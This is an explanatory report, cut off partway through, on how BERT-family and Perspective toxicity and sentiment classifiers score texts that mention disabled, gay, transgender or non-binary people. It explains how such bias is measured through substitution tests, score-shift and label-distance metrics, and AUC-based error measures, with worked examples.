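# How BERT toxicity and sentiment scores change when a text mentions disability, sexual orientation or non-binary gender

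## Toxicity scores, sentiment scores and what counts as unintended bias

Toxicity classifiers are programs that rate how likely readers are to find a text rude or hostile. Sentiment classifiers rate how positive or negative a text is. News sites and social platforms use toxicity scores to help moderate comments, and companies use sentiment scores to track what people write about their products. Developers have built many of these classifiers on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, or on closely related models. A recurring fault is that they give a harmless sentence a worse score because it mentions a disabled, gay, transgender or non-binary person.

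"I am a person with mental illness" is a harmless sentence, with no insult, threat or swear word. *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) reports that the Perspective API, a public toxicity-scoring service from Google's unit Jigsaw, gave it 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher number means more likely to be toxic. "I am a person" scored 0.08 and "I am a tall person" scored 0.03, so adding a description does not by itself raise the score.

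Scores of this sort had already drawn public attention three years earlier. Motherboard's *Google's Sentiment Analyzer Thinks Being Gay Is Bad* (2017) reported how Google's Cloud Natural Language API, which returns a sentiment score from -1 to 1, rated simple statements. The API scored "I'm Christian" as positive, "I'm a Jew" as slightly negative, a statement of being homosexual as negative and a statement of being a dog as neutral. Google apologised and promised to correct the case. A handful of sentences cannot show how often the tool made such errors, but researchers later ran the same kind of comparison on thousands of sentences. Google's 2017 tool predates BERT. Perspective's model was not a BERT model either, although it too had been trained on comments that people had rated.

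### How a BERT-family classifier arrives at a score

BERT cuts a text into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary, so a common word such as "person" stays whole and a rare word is split into several pieces. It then replaces each piece with a vector, a list of numbers. BERT-base, the standard size, uses vectors of 768 numbers and passes them through 12 layers. Each layer recalculates every vector as a weighted mixture of the vectors around it. By the last layer, "blind" has a different vector in "a blind person" than in "a blind alley". Older systems gave each word one fixed vector, whatever its neighbours.

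The weights in those layers come from two rounds of training. In the first, called pretraining, the software hides about 15 per cent of the pieces in a large body of text, and the network outputs a probability for every piece that might fill each gap. The training procedure then adjusts the weights so that the correct piece becomes a little more probable. This method, called masked-word prediction, needs no human labels. Through it, the network learns which words tend to appear near the words for a group in ordinary text, before anyone trains it on rated comments.

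For the second round, developers add a small output layer and train the network further on texts that people have rated. BERT places a special marker at the start of every text, and the output layer takes the marker's final vector, h, as a summary of the whole. It computes one number, z = w·h + b, where w and b are further weights, and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

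A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a z of 2 gives 0.88 and a z of −2 gives 0.12. Training brings the score p closer to the raters' label y, which is 1 for a toxic comment and 0 for a harmless one, by lowering the loss −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]. For a harmless comment, the loss is 0.97 at a score of 0.62 and 0.08 at a score of 0.08. In *Lost in Distillation*, Chvasta, Lees and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier this way by further training Google's public BERT-base on 1.8 million rated comments.

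An identity phrase (the words that name a person's group) contributes to h along with the rest of the sentence. If its contribution tends to raise z, the score rises even when the rest of the sentence is friendly. BERT's context vectors let the network treat "gay" differently in an insult and in a self-description, but whether a trained model does so has to be tested.

RoBERTa, DistilBERT, XLM-R and HateBERT share BERT's basic design, and together the five models make up the BERT family. RoBERTa was pretrained for longer on more text, DistilBERT is smaller, XLM-R covers about a hundred languages, and HateBERT had extra pretraining on comments from banned Reddit communities.

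Whoever uses the classifier chooses the score above which a comment counts as toxic. *Biases in Toxicity Detection Models* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual cut-off for Perspective between 0.5 and 0.7. A site with a cut-off of 0.5 would have hidden the sentence about mental illness, while one with a cut-off of 0.7 would have published it. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) explains that Jigsaw meant the score as the likelihood that a reader would find the comment toxic, so a comment scored 0.9 is more likely to be found toxic than one scored 0.6, but not necessarily more abusive. According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), even this interpretation overstates what the score means. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection that was half toxic and half harmless, unlike any real comment section, so a score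 of 0.62 does not mean that 62 readers in a hundred would object.

### What the raters judged

A toxicity classifier is trained to reproduce the ratings people gave its training comments, so its scores depend on how the rating task was worded. Jigsaw had crowd workers label comments "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment, without seeing the conversation it came from. The guidance, quoted in Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, defined "Toxic" as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that was somewhat likely to make the rater leave a discussion or give up on sharing a view. It defined "Very Toxic" as a very hateful, aggressive or disrespectful comment that was very likely to do so.

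Rieder and Skop quote a slightly different version of the instructions, in which a comment counts as toxic if it is rude "or otherwise somewhat likely" to drive a user away. Hartmann and colleagues emphasize the "or". Jigsaw's public definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave, but the instructions required only one of these. A rater following the instructions could therefore label a polite sentence about someone's sexuality toxic if they believed the subject would put people off, and a rater who dislikes the subject may well believe that. It is hard to establish how often this happened because, as Hartmann and colleagues also note, Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were.

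Sentiment is a different property from toxicity. "My father died this morning" is negative but not toxic, while "I love watching idiots like you lose" is an insult with a cheerful tone. Developers can train a BERT-family model for sentiment by the steps described above, using text labeled positive or negative (often product or film reviews) instead of text with toxicity ratings. One common way to get a score from -1 to 1 is to subtract the probability of "negative" from the probability of "positive".

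In practice, toxicity scores can track negative sentiment. Toxic comments are full of negative words, and a classifier can match most of its labels by relying on them. A phrase such as "mental illness" may then be scored as both toxic and negative. ConceptNet's 2017 blog post *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* goes further, claiming that Perspective simply equated toxicity with negative sentiment, and negative sentiment with whatever a set of word vectors had placed among bad words. This misdescribes the training, since Jigsaw's labels came from questions about toxicity.

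### The Jigsaw data, Toxic-BERT and Perspective

Much of the research uses two public datasets. Jigsaw released the older one in 2018 for a competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. It holds about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, and Jigsaw says 5,000 people rated them. The labels cover general toxicity and five narrower types, including threats, insults and "identity hate". They do not record which groups a harmless comment mentions.

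The Civil Comments dataset comes from a commenting service for news sites that closed in 2017. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes 1.8 million comments with toxicity ratings, about 450,000 of which also have labels for the groups they mention. Raters picked these groups from lists. The list for gender offered male, female, transgender and "other gender", and the list for sexual orientation offered heterosexual, homosexual, bisexual and other. The list for disability offered physical, intellectual or learning, psychiatric or mental illness, and other.

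The list of labels limits what anyone can measure with the data. Non-binary people have no label of their own and fall under "other gender". Borkan and colleagues counted 53,429 comments that mention women, 10,997 that mention homosexuality and 2,499 that mention transgender people. Hutchinson and colleagues found 4,889 mentions of mental illness and fewer than 100 for each of the other three disability labels. Comments about several of these groups are also labeled toxic more often than the average comment.

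Toxic-BERT, also called Detoxify after its software package, is a set of free classifiers that the content-moderation company Unitary trained on these datasets. The versions are hard to compare because Unitary used a different member of the BERT family for each of Jigsaw's three competitions. The "original" and "unbiased" versions, for example, differ in their network as well as their training data. The name "unbiased" describes an aim, since Unitary's own team wrote in Scientific American that all three versions were still likely to show some bias. The team also reported that "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scored 99.7 per cent for toxicity but only 0.05 per cent without the word "stupid".

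Perspective opened in 2017 and, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, will close on 31 December 2026. A website sends it a comment and receives a toxicity score, and can also request scores for attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. Many of the best-known findings about identity phrases come from this service. They are probably not findings about BERT, although writers sometimes cite them that way. Jigsaw launched the sixth version of the English toxicity model, TOXICITY@6, in August 2018, two months before the BERT paper appeared. Rieder and Skop found that it was still the latest version in 2021, and described a production system that ran on GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors.

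On 9 December 2021 Jigsaw added ten languages with a new model. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a Charformer, a network that builds its own units from raw bytes instead of using a fixed vocabulary of word pieces. Like BERT, it is pretrained to fill in hidden stretches of text, but it has an added decoder that writes out the missing stretch. Jigsaw had already tried other models for these languages, including BERT models, but each was too inaccurate, too biased or too slow. The languages already in service, including English, stayed on their existing models at that point, and Jigsaw planned to move them over later.

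| Classifier | Network | Training comments | BERT family? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, TOXICITY@1 (2017) to TOXICITY@6 (2018) | Neural networks that predate BERT | Wikipedia and unpublished comments | No |
| Perspective, ten languages added in December 2021 | Charformer | Unpublished comments in many languages | No |
| Toxic-BERT "original" | BERT | 2018 Wikipedia data | Yes |
| Toxic-BERT "unbiased" | RoBERTa | Civil Comments | Yes |
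| Toxic-BERT "multilingual" | XLM-R | Both datasets, for use in seven languages | Yes |

Some of Perspective's English scores may derive indirectly from BERT. Chvasta and colleagues, who worked at Jigsaw, had a large BERT model score 28 million comments and then trained a smaller, faster network of an older type to reproduce the scores, but they do not say which of their models answered public requests. Jigsaw also retrained the service without announcing every change, as Hartmann and colleagues complain, so a text's Perspective score may depend on when it was collected.

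### Defining unintended bias

The usual definition of unintended bias comes from Jigsaw researchers Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. They had noticed that early toxicity models gave unreasonably high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". Those models were convolutional networks, which detect short runs of words, trained on 127,820 Wikipedia comments. The researchers point out that every classifier is biased by design. A toxicity model is meant to score toxic comments higher than others, but not to score comments by the gender or sexuality of the people in them. They define a model as having unintended bias if it "performs better for comments about some groups than for comments ...". For their experiments, they narrowed this to comments that contain particular identity terms.

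They distinguish this bias from unfairness, which depends on how people use the scores. Suppose three sites use the same model, which scores every comment containing the word "gay" above the cut-off. The first site deletes those comments, which makes it harder to discuss anything to do with being gay. The second sends the highest-scoring comments to its moderators first, so it may publish comments containing "gay" sooner than the rest, which disadvantages everyone else. The third holds all comments and publishes them in one batch, so the bias may not harm any author.

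"Performs better" refers to errors, but Borkan and colleagues describe a case that error counts would miss. A classifier may score all comments about a group slightly higher, both toxic and harmless, while one cut-off still separates the two. It makes no errors at that cut-off, but harmless comments about the group score closer to it. Borkan and colleagues think that whether this matters depends on how the classifier is used. To cover both situations, unintended bias can be defined as a difference between groups in a model's scores or errors that the task does not call for.

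Whether a high toxicity score indicates unintended bias depends largely on what the task requires. "I hate all gay people" deserves a high score because it is abuse aimed at a group. A high score for "gay people are just like everyone else" is a false positive, meaning that the classifier has marked a harmless text as toxic. Comments that mention gay people include both abuse and ordinary talk, so a higher average score across all of them could reflect correct detections, false positives or both.

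The definition also concerns what a text is about, not who wrote it. Researchers have found that toxicity classifiers over-flag African-American English, a bias triggered by how a text is written, whether or not it mentions a group. In *The Authors Matter*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021) call bias triggered by identity terms "explicit" and bias tied to authors "implicit". Dixon and colleagues focused on content partly because the people who run a classifier seldom know anything about the author. In practice, a text's subject and its author's identity overlap, because a person who writes "I am a deaf woman" is usually a deaf woman.

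A model can also miss abuse, which is the opposite error to flagging harmless text. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective overlooks hatred against marginalised groups while flagging too much of their harmless speech. If a model misses more abuse of one group than of another, its performance is unequal, which fits Dixon and colleagues' definition of unintended bias. Missed abuse needs to be counted separately from false positives, because lowering all scores for comments about a group would reduce false positives but let more abuse through.

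The definition of unintended bias is harder to apply to sentiment scores when a text mentions a condition that involves sadness. A sentiment classifier is right to rate "My depression came back this winter and I stopped seeing my friends" as strongly negative, because the sentence reports something bad. "My sister has depression" is less clear. Depression involves low mood, so the sentence should arguably score somewhat lower than "My sister has a bicycle", but there is no agreed standard for how much lower. Hutchinson and colleagues saw both desirable and undesirable associations in the sentiment model they tested. Neither sentence about depression is rude, so any rise in the toxicity score caused by the word "depression" is unintended. A negative sentiment score is stronger evidence of bias when the phrase is "a gay man" than when it is "a person with depression", because being gay implies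 nothing about anyone's mood.

Outdated words for disability raise a different problem. Hutchinson and colleagues collected 56 phrases and sorted them, with the help of guidelines from three US organisations, into recommended ones such as "a blind person" and non-recommended ones such as "a sight-deficient person". Some readers find the second phrase offensive, and the raters' instructions asked about exactly that kind of reaction, so a somewhat higher score for it can be defended. A defence of the whole rise does not follow. Write s for the score of a sentence with a given phrase in it, and the rise splits into two parts:

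s(outdated) − s(no disability) = [s(recommended) − s(no disability)] + [s(outdated) − s(recommended)]

The first bracket measures how much the score worsens when a text mentions blindness in words that the guidelines approve, which is unintended bias. The second measures how much it worsens when the disfavoured phrase replaces the approved one, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is unintended bias. Hutchinson and colleagues call their two-way split of phrases the coarsest view of complicated social norms, and it is based on American usage. An older person may also use the disfavoured phrase about themselves without contempt, and a classifier that receives only the text cannot take that into account.

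## Measuring bias by changing only the identity phrase

A substitution test changes only the identity phrase in a sentence and records how the score moves. "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated" should get the same score, however negative that score should be, so the test needs no human ratings. This makes it cheap and popular. Weber, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Queer NLP*, a survey of research on language technology and queer people, that the most common way to bring out bias in language models is to fill identity terms into fixed sentence frames, called templates.

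Early large-scale tests looked at gender and race. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, wrote 11 templates, such as "The conversation with … was heartbreaking". They filled the blank with pairs like "my mom" and "my dad", and with first names common among African Americans or European Americans. They ran the resulting 8,640 sentences through 219 entries to a competition for programs that rate emotion or sentiment in tweets from 0 to 1, all of which predate BERT. Depending on the task, 75 to 86 per cent of the entries gave consistently higher scores to sentences about one gender. The average difference in those entries was at most 0.03, although the largest difference for a single pair was 0.34. The test had no phrases for gay, transgender or disabled people, but the researchers listed trans and queer people among the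 groups they hoped to add.

A year later, *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) used real comments instead of templates. The researchers drew 1,000 comments containing "he" or "she" from each of four online collections and replaced one pronoun in each comment with the name of a controversial public figure. They then scored the results with an unnamed toxicity model and an unnamed sentiment model. In a simpler illustration, the toxicity model scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69. The method works with any phrase that fits the slot, and later researchers used it for disability.

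### Score shift, score deviation and label distance

Let f(x) be the score of a sentence x, and let x_n be the same sentence with identity phrase n in it. The score shift is:

shift(x, n) = f(x_n) − f(x)

A positive shift in a toxicity score, or a negative shift in a sentiment score, means that the phrase made the text look worse. To get one number for a phrase, Prabhakaran and colleagues average its shifts over a collection X of |X| sentences. They call the result score sensitivity:

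ScoreSens(n) = (1/|X|) · Σ [f(x_n) − f(x)], summed over all x in X

Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023), in *Automated Ableism*, used this measure to test four sentiment tools and two versions of Toxic-BERT for disability bias. They call the measure an average, but their printed formula omits the division by |X|, so it gives a sum that grows with the size of the test set. Their figures are evidently averages, because they describe a value of −0.25 as a drop of that size in a sentence's score.

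Score deviation measures how far the scores spread when only the phrase changes. It takes the standard deviation of a sentence's scores across a list N of phrases, then averages over the sentences:

ScoreDev = (1/|X|) · Σ SD[f(x_n) for all n in N], summed over all x in X

The score deviation measures how much the scores vary between phrases, without using the original sentence's score. If every phrase on the list raised the score by 0.3, the score deviation would be zero.

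Label distance depends on the cut-off. Let A be the set of original sentences that the classifier marks as toxic, and B_n the set it marks once they contain phrase n. Then:

LabelDist = (1/|N|) · Σ [1 − |A ∩ B_n| / |A ∪ B_n|], summed over all n in N

The fraction is the number of sentences marked both times divided by the number marked at least once. Sentences that stay below the cut-off both times do not count, so a label distance of 0.9 does not mean that 90 per cent of all the sentences changed label. If a classifier marks one sentence in 1,000, and after the change marks that one and nine others, the label distance is 0.9, although only nine labels in 1,000 have changed. Venkit and colleagues report a label distance of 0.92 for Toxic-BERT "original" with everyday disability words, but a mean shift of only 0.06.

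### A worked example from Perspective

Hutchinson and colleagues published Perspective scores for the same descriptions in two sentence frames. The shifts below are relative to the scores for "I am a person" and "I will fight for people". Shifts are calculated the same way for a BERT-family classifier.

| Description added | "I am …" | Shift | "I will fight for …" | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | – | 0.14 | – |
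| Tall | 0.03 | −0.05 | – | – |
| Blind | 0.39 | +0.31 | 0.29 | +0.15 |
| Deaf | 0.44 | +0.36 | 0.42 | +0.28 |
| With mental illness | 0.62 | +0.54 | 0.54 | +0.40 |

For "I am a deaf person" the shift is 0.44 − 0.08 = 0.36, and for "I am a person with mental illness" it is 0.62 − 0.08 = 0.54. With a cut-off of 0.5, only the two sentences about mental illness are labelled toxic, so the labels alone don't show the effect of "deaf". But "I am a deaf person" scores only 0.06 below the cut-off, compared with 0.42 for "I am a person", so a mildly rude word could push a deaf writer's text over it much more easily. Lowering the cut-off to 0.4 would also make both sentences about deaf people false positives.

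Averaged over the two frames, score sensitivity is 0.23 for blindness, 0.32 for deafness and 0.47 for mental illness. At a cut-off of 0.5, the label distance for mental illness is 1, the maximum, because neither original sentence reaches the cut-off and both altered ones do. For blindness and deafness the formula gives 0/0, because no original or altered sentence reaches the cut-off. The shift also varies considerably with the frame. For blindness, it is half as large in the second frame as in the first.

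### Why the size of the shift depends on the surrounding text

Hutchinson and colleagues found a much smaller shift in natural text. They replaced "he" or "she" with phrases for disabled people in 1,000 Reddit sentences. Perspective's toxicity score rose by an average of 0.007 for recommended phrases and 0.057 for non-recommended ones. The shift for "I am a deaf person" is about fifty times the 0.007 average, although "a deaf person" is a recommended phrase.

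The main reason is probably that "I am a deaf person" contains little besides the identity phrase. In a longer comment, the other words determine most of the score. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found a weaker version of this effect in their sentiment tests, where gender gaps tended to be larger in sentences without an emotion word, such as "I saw … in the market". Prabhakaran and colleagues found that the score shifts were smaller for comments that were more toxic to begin with (correlation −0.48).

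Part of the effect comes from the last step in a BERT-family model, which compresses the output z into a score between 0 and 1. If an identity phrase always adds 1 to z, the score of a borderline text with z = 0 rises from 0.50 to 0.73. The score of a clearly harmless text with z = −4 rises only from 0.02 to 0.05, and that of a clearly toxic text with z = 3 rises only from 0.95 to 0.98.

The two results also have different baselines. "A deaf person" is compared with "a person" in the short sentences, but with "he" or "she" in the Reddit sentences, and these pronouns may have toxicity associations of their own. Averaging also hides differences between sentences, because positive and negative shifts cancel out and a few large shifts barely change the mean when most are small. If a phrase raised the score by 0.35 in two sentences out of a hundred and left the others unchanged, the mean shift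 would be 0.007.

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, averaged the size of each score change and ignored its direction, so increases and decreases did not cancel out. When they swapped identity terms in real, non-toxic forum comments of up to about ten words, their toxicity model's score changed by 0.140 on average. In non-toxic template sentences, it changed by 0.180. These numbers can't be compared directly with Perspective's, because the model was a convolutional network that predates BERT and the terms covered many groups. But they show that large changes can occur in real comments, at least short ones.

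The 0.36 figure applies to someone who introduces themselves in one line, while 0.007 is the average effect of inserting a disability phrase into Reddit sentences that were mostly about something else. Neither figure is an estimate for comments that disabled people write about their own lives, which may well contain many short statements like those one-line introductions.

### Objections to the word lists

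Some identity phrases contain words that are negative in themselves. The clinical terms in Venkit and colleagues' test were "Autism Spectrum Disorder", "Attention Deficit Disorder", "Depression", "Hearing Loss" and "Visual Impairment". Words like "loss" and "disorder" are negative in most texts, so a lower score may come from the word rather than from anything the model has learned about disabled people. This probably happened with VADER, a sentiment tool that looks words up in a rated list. Its score fell by 0.25 with the clinical terms and by only 0.05 with everyday ones such as "deaf" and "blind".

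Words like "loss" cannot explain the rise in Toxic-BERT's scores, because the "original" version's toxicity score rose by 0.01 with the clinical terms and by 0.06 with the everyday ones. The everyday list does, however, include "mentally handicapped", which some readers find offensive. Even when a negative word does cause the shift, the score may still be wrong. "My neighbour with hearing loss has a butterfly garden" is not a negative statement, and someone sorting comments by sentiment gets the wrong result whatever the cause.

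The comparison phrases also complicate the measurement. People seldom write "a straight person" or "a non-disabled person", the obvious counterparts of "a gay person" and "a disabled person". They usually write "a person", and specify straight or non-disabled mainly when the subject is already sexuality or disability. Venkit and colleagues' list for people without disabilities also includes "allistic", which means not autistic, and "visually enabled". Such phrases probably appear too rarely in training data for a classifier to learn much about them. A gap between the scores for "autistic" and "allistic" may therefore reflect how common the words are as well as which group they name.

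In *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025) offer a partial remedy by giving unnatural sentences less weight. They tested gender bias in masked-word prediction, using BERT and related models, and measured how well each model could predict the test sentences. On their scale, where a higher number means a less predictable sentence, "She is a considerate person" scored 1.8 for BERT-large and "She is a concerned person" scored 13.8. A tester can also avoid the counterpart phrase without a new statistical method by comparing the identity phrase with a control sentence that names no group, as Hutchinson and colleagues did with "I am a person" and Venkit and colleagues did with 420 control sentences. Hardly anyone writes "I am a person" either, so it helps to use several baselines. The shift for deafness is 0.41 instead of 0.36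 when measured from "I am a tall person", a difference too small to matter.

Ordinary adjectives make a useful baseline only if they are neutral. Venkit and colleagues chose "good", "new", "great", "big" and "high" because they are among the most common in English. "Good" and "great" are praise, so a disability phrase may look worse next to them than it should. "My high friend" suggests drugs. An earlier version of the study, *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis* (Venkit and Wilson, 2021), used better choices, including "ordinary" and "tall". The praise words made little difference to the template results. They left the Toxic-BERT scores unchanged from the control sentences and moved the sentiment scores by 0.05 at most, usually downwards. DistilBERT's sentiment score fell by 0.05 with these adjectives and by 0.15 with the everyday disability words,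 so perhaps a third of its apparent disability bias is a reaction to any added adjective.

A swap can also change the meaning of a sentence so much that the score ought to change. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay", a common insult, and "That's so straight", which is not one. Swapping identity words that have several meanings can also produce nonsense, such as when a program turns "go straight home" into "go gay home". An attack on one group may stop being an attack when the program names another, so Garg and colleagues expected fewer legitimate score differences in non-toxic comments. They analysed toxic and non-toxic comments separately and concentrated on the non-toxic ones. Prabhakaran and colleagues accept that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get different scores, but argue that a trend across many varied sentences still indicates bias.

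### Objections to the templates

Small changes to a template can change the measured bias. Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun (2022), in *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models*, gave the text-generating model GPT-2 openings such as "The metalsmith said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. The average gap was between 0.14 and 0.18, depending on the size of the model. With longer openings adapted from Wikipedia, it was 0.04 to 0.06. When they replaced the occupation in the templates with "person", a gap of 0.08 to 0.13 remained, which means that much of the apparent stereotype about occupations was a general preference for "he". The gap also changed with the verb, from 0.006 for "wanted that" to 0.040 for "desired that".

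In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) found that rewording a template can change the gender bias measured in classifiers built on RoBERTa, a BERT-family model. They took Kiritchenko and Mohammad's seven templates with emotion words and rewrote them in 40 ways that kept the meaning. For example, "The situation makes … feel angry" became "… is feeling angry due to the situation". Thirteen of the 40 rewrites changed the result: nine made a significant bias disappear, three made one appear and one reversed its direction.

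Rewriting five of the toxicity templates designed by Dixon and colleagues reduced a measure of how much the model's false positives varied across identity terms by 25 per cent, but increased the matching measure for missed toxicity by 127 per cent. The size of a bias measured with a few templates is therefore not very reliable on its own. Its direction is more reliable, since only one rewrite in 40 turned a bias against one gender into a bias against the other.

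Using more templates helps, and so does using natural sentences, which vary in ways that a researcher would not think of. However, replacing a pronoun in a natural sentence with an identity phrase can make the sentence awkward or false. Venkit and colleagues found worse scores for disability terms in both templates and natural sentences, so their templates alone are unlikely to have produced the effect. A developer could also train a model to pass published templates. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) checked for this in two commercial language models with a bias between places, and found that the bias was no weaker under the original wording than under four rewordings.

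The number of test sentences can be misleading as well. *I'm sorry to hear that* (2022) describes a collection of 460,000 test sentences that come from just 26 templates. In Seshadri and colleagues' toxicity test, a single template accounted for about 72,000 of the 75,700 original sentences. Venkit and Wilson's 4,201 sentences from social media came from 70 on Reddit and 141 on Twitter, each repeated with about 20 different terms. Scores for sentences from the same source resemble each other, so they are not independent observations. A standard formula gives the number of independent sentences that n related ones are worth:

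n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of versions of each source sentence, and r is the correlation between their scores. With 20 versions and a correlation of 0.5, the 4,201 sentences provide about as much information as 400 independent ones. An ordinary significance test that treats all 4,201 as independent can make a small difference look far more certain than it is. *evalci* (2026), which describes a statistics package for testing language models, cites work in which error bars that allowed for repeated items were more than three times as wide as the usual ones.

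Comparing each altered sentence with its original removes some of this dependence, because anything peculiar to the original affects both scores. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did this, and set a stricter threshold for significance because they ran 438 tests. But score changes from the same template may still be similar. Shrestha and colleagues account for this with a mixed model, a regression that estimates the group difference while letting each template and word have its own effect. When they reanalysed gender bias from two earlier studies this way, the direction was the same every time. Three of the four estimates barely changed, and the fourth shrank from −1.18 to −0.83.

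In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) raise a newer objection, which applies even to a test with perfect statistics. A model may react to any change in wording, whether or not it involves a group. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.1 per cent when they only paraphrased a sentence. They recommend comparing every swap with a paraphrase that changes about as many words.

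This is a serious problem for score deviation and label distance, which count movement in any direction. It matters less for the average score shift, because random score changes caused by wording should largely cancel out over many sentences. Yang and colleagues' results fit this. Most of the gender and race effects they re-examined were no larger than the effect of paraphrasing, but a test that took direction into account still found a clear gender bias when models classified biographies as describing a professor or a nurse. They studied large language models, and paraphrasing may change the scores of a BERT classifier less, or more, since it always gives the same text the same score. "I am a tall person", which scores lower than "I am a person", is a crude version of their control.

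A well-controlled substitution test can also show that apparent bias comes mostly from the test data. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four large language models as hate speech detectors with 421 templates, each filled in identically for seven groups, including gay, transgender and disabled people. For each group, they compared a model's error rate with its error rate on the same sentences about the other six, and they based their error bars on whole templates instead of single sentences. On the full test set, the models had seemed to flag harmless sentences about some groups more than others. Most of that difference disappeared in the matched templates, because it came from reclaimed slurs that the full test set contained only for certain groups. Two models still missed more hate aimed at women.

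A score shift of zero does not mean the scores are correct. Garg and colleagues built one version of their model that replaced many identity words with the same placeholder before scoring. It gave "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" 0.61 each, so a site with a cut-off of 0.5 would hide both.

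## Measuring bias by comparing errors on labelled text

A substitution test measures how far an identity phrase moves a score, but the shift changes a moderator's decision only if the score crosses the cut-off. The harm therefore depends on how many comments about the group score just below the cut-off. Researchers cannot learn this from invented sentences, so they also run classifiers on real comments that people have rated and count the mistakes for each group.

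The simplest count is the false positive rate:

FPR = harmless comments marked toxic / all harmless comments

A classifier's false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that it marks as toxic. The false positive rate gap is the rate for harmless comments that mention a group minus the rate for other harmless comments. Suppose a classifier marks as toxic 30 of 200 harmless comments that mention gay people and 400 of 10,000 other harmless comments. The rates are 15 and 4 per cent, so the gap is 11 percentage points. The rate for all 10,200 comments is 4.2 per cent, which does not show the difference. Researchers calculate a false negative rate gap in the same way, from the toxic comments that the classifier marks as harmless.

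Both gaps are measured at a single cut-off. A classifier may show a large gap at 0.5 and almost none at 0.9, where it flags very few comments about any group. Borkan and colleagues wanted measures based on the scores themselves, because users of a toxicity model choose different cut-offs and some only use the scores to sort comments.

### Three measures that need no cut-off

Borkan and colleagues base their measures on AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. An AUC of 1 means that some cut-off separates toxic from harmless comments perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. They divide the test comments into those that mention a group and the rest, which they call the background. They then choose which of these sets to take the toxic comments from and which to take the harmless ones from. In the measures' names below, "positive" means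 toxic and "negative" means harmless.

| Measure | Harmless comments | Toxic comments | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Mention the group | Mention the group | The classifier confuses abuse and ordinary talk about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Mention the group | Background | False positives for the group |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Background | Mention the group | Missed abuse in comments about the group |

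BPSN AUC comes closest to measuring the fault this report examines, and it is easy to work out by hand. Suppose a model scores two harmless comments that mention gay people at 0.4 and 0.7, and two toxic background comments at 0.6 and 0.9. Pairing each toxic comment with each harmless one gives four pairs. The toxic comment scores higher in every pair except 0.6 against 0.7, so three of the four are in the right order and the BPSN AUC is 0.75.

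We can add two toxic comments that mention gay people, scored 0.8 and 0.95, and two harmless background comments, scored 0.1 and 0.3. Subgroup AUC is then 1, because both toxic comments about gay people outscore both harmless comments about them. BNSP AUC is also 1. The classifier separates toxic from harmless comments about gay people, but scores both kinds too high. A cut-off of 0.5 hides the harmless comment scored 0.7. Raising the cut-off to 0.75 keeps that comment visible, but also leaves the toxic background comment scored 0.6 visible.

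A high BNSP AUC is weak evidence of fairness. Raising the score of every comment that mentions a group moves the toxic ones further above non-toxic background comments, which improves BNSP AUC but worsens BPSN AUC.

For shifts too small to put comments in the wrong order, Borkan and colleagues add the average equality gap. It compares like with like, for example harmless comments about the group with harmless background comments:

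gap = 0.5 − (chance that a random background comment outscores a random comment about the group)

The gap ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and 0 means no overall shift. It detects shifts well but is a poor measure of how much harm they do. In simulated data, a small upward shift produced a gap of 0.42 while BPSN AUC was still 0.99. A larger shift lowered BPSN AUC to 0.76 but raised the gap only to 0.5, its maximum.

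The researchers tested the measures on the first and sixth versions of Perspective, neither of them a BERT model, using about 77,000 template sentences. The first version had a BPSN AUC of 0.43 for "homosexual", 0.57 for "gay" and 0.67 for "lesbian". The 0.43 means that a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more often than not. Yet subgroup AUC was at least 0.98 for all three words, the same pattern as in the worked example. In the sixth version, the BPSN AUCs rose to 0.91, 0.84 and 0.98. Real comments showed more bias than the templates. In the first version, this bias was worst in comments of under 100 characters, and score shifts depend on length in a similar way.

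### Which groups the benchmarks count

In 2019 Jigsaw built these measures into a second Kaggle contest, using the Civil Comments data. According to Jigsaw slides published by the conference organiser Data Council, more than 3,000 teams took part and the winners used BERT models. For each of the three measures, the contest combined the values m of the N groups with a power mean:

M = ((1/N) · Σ m^p)^(1/p), with p = −5

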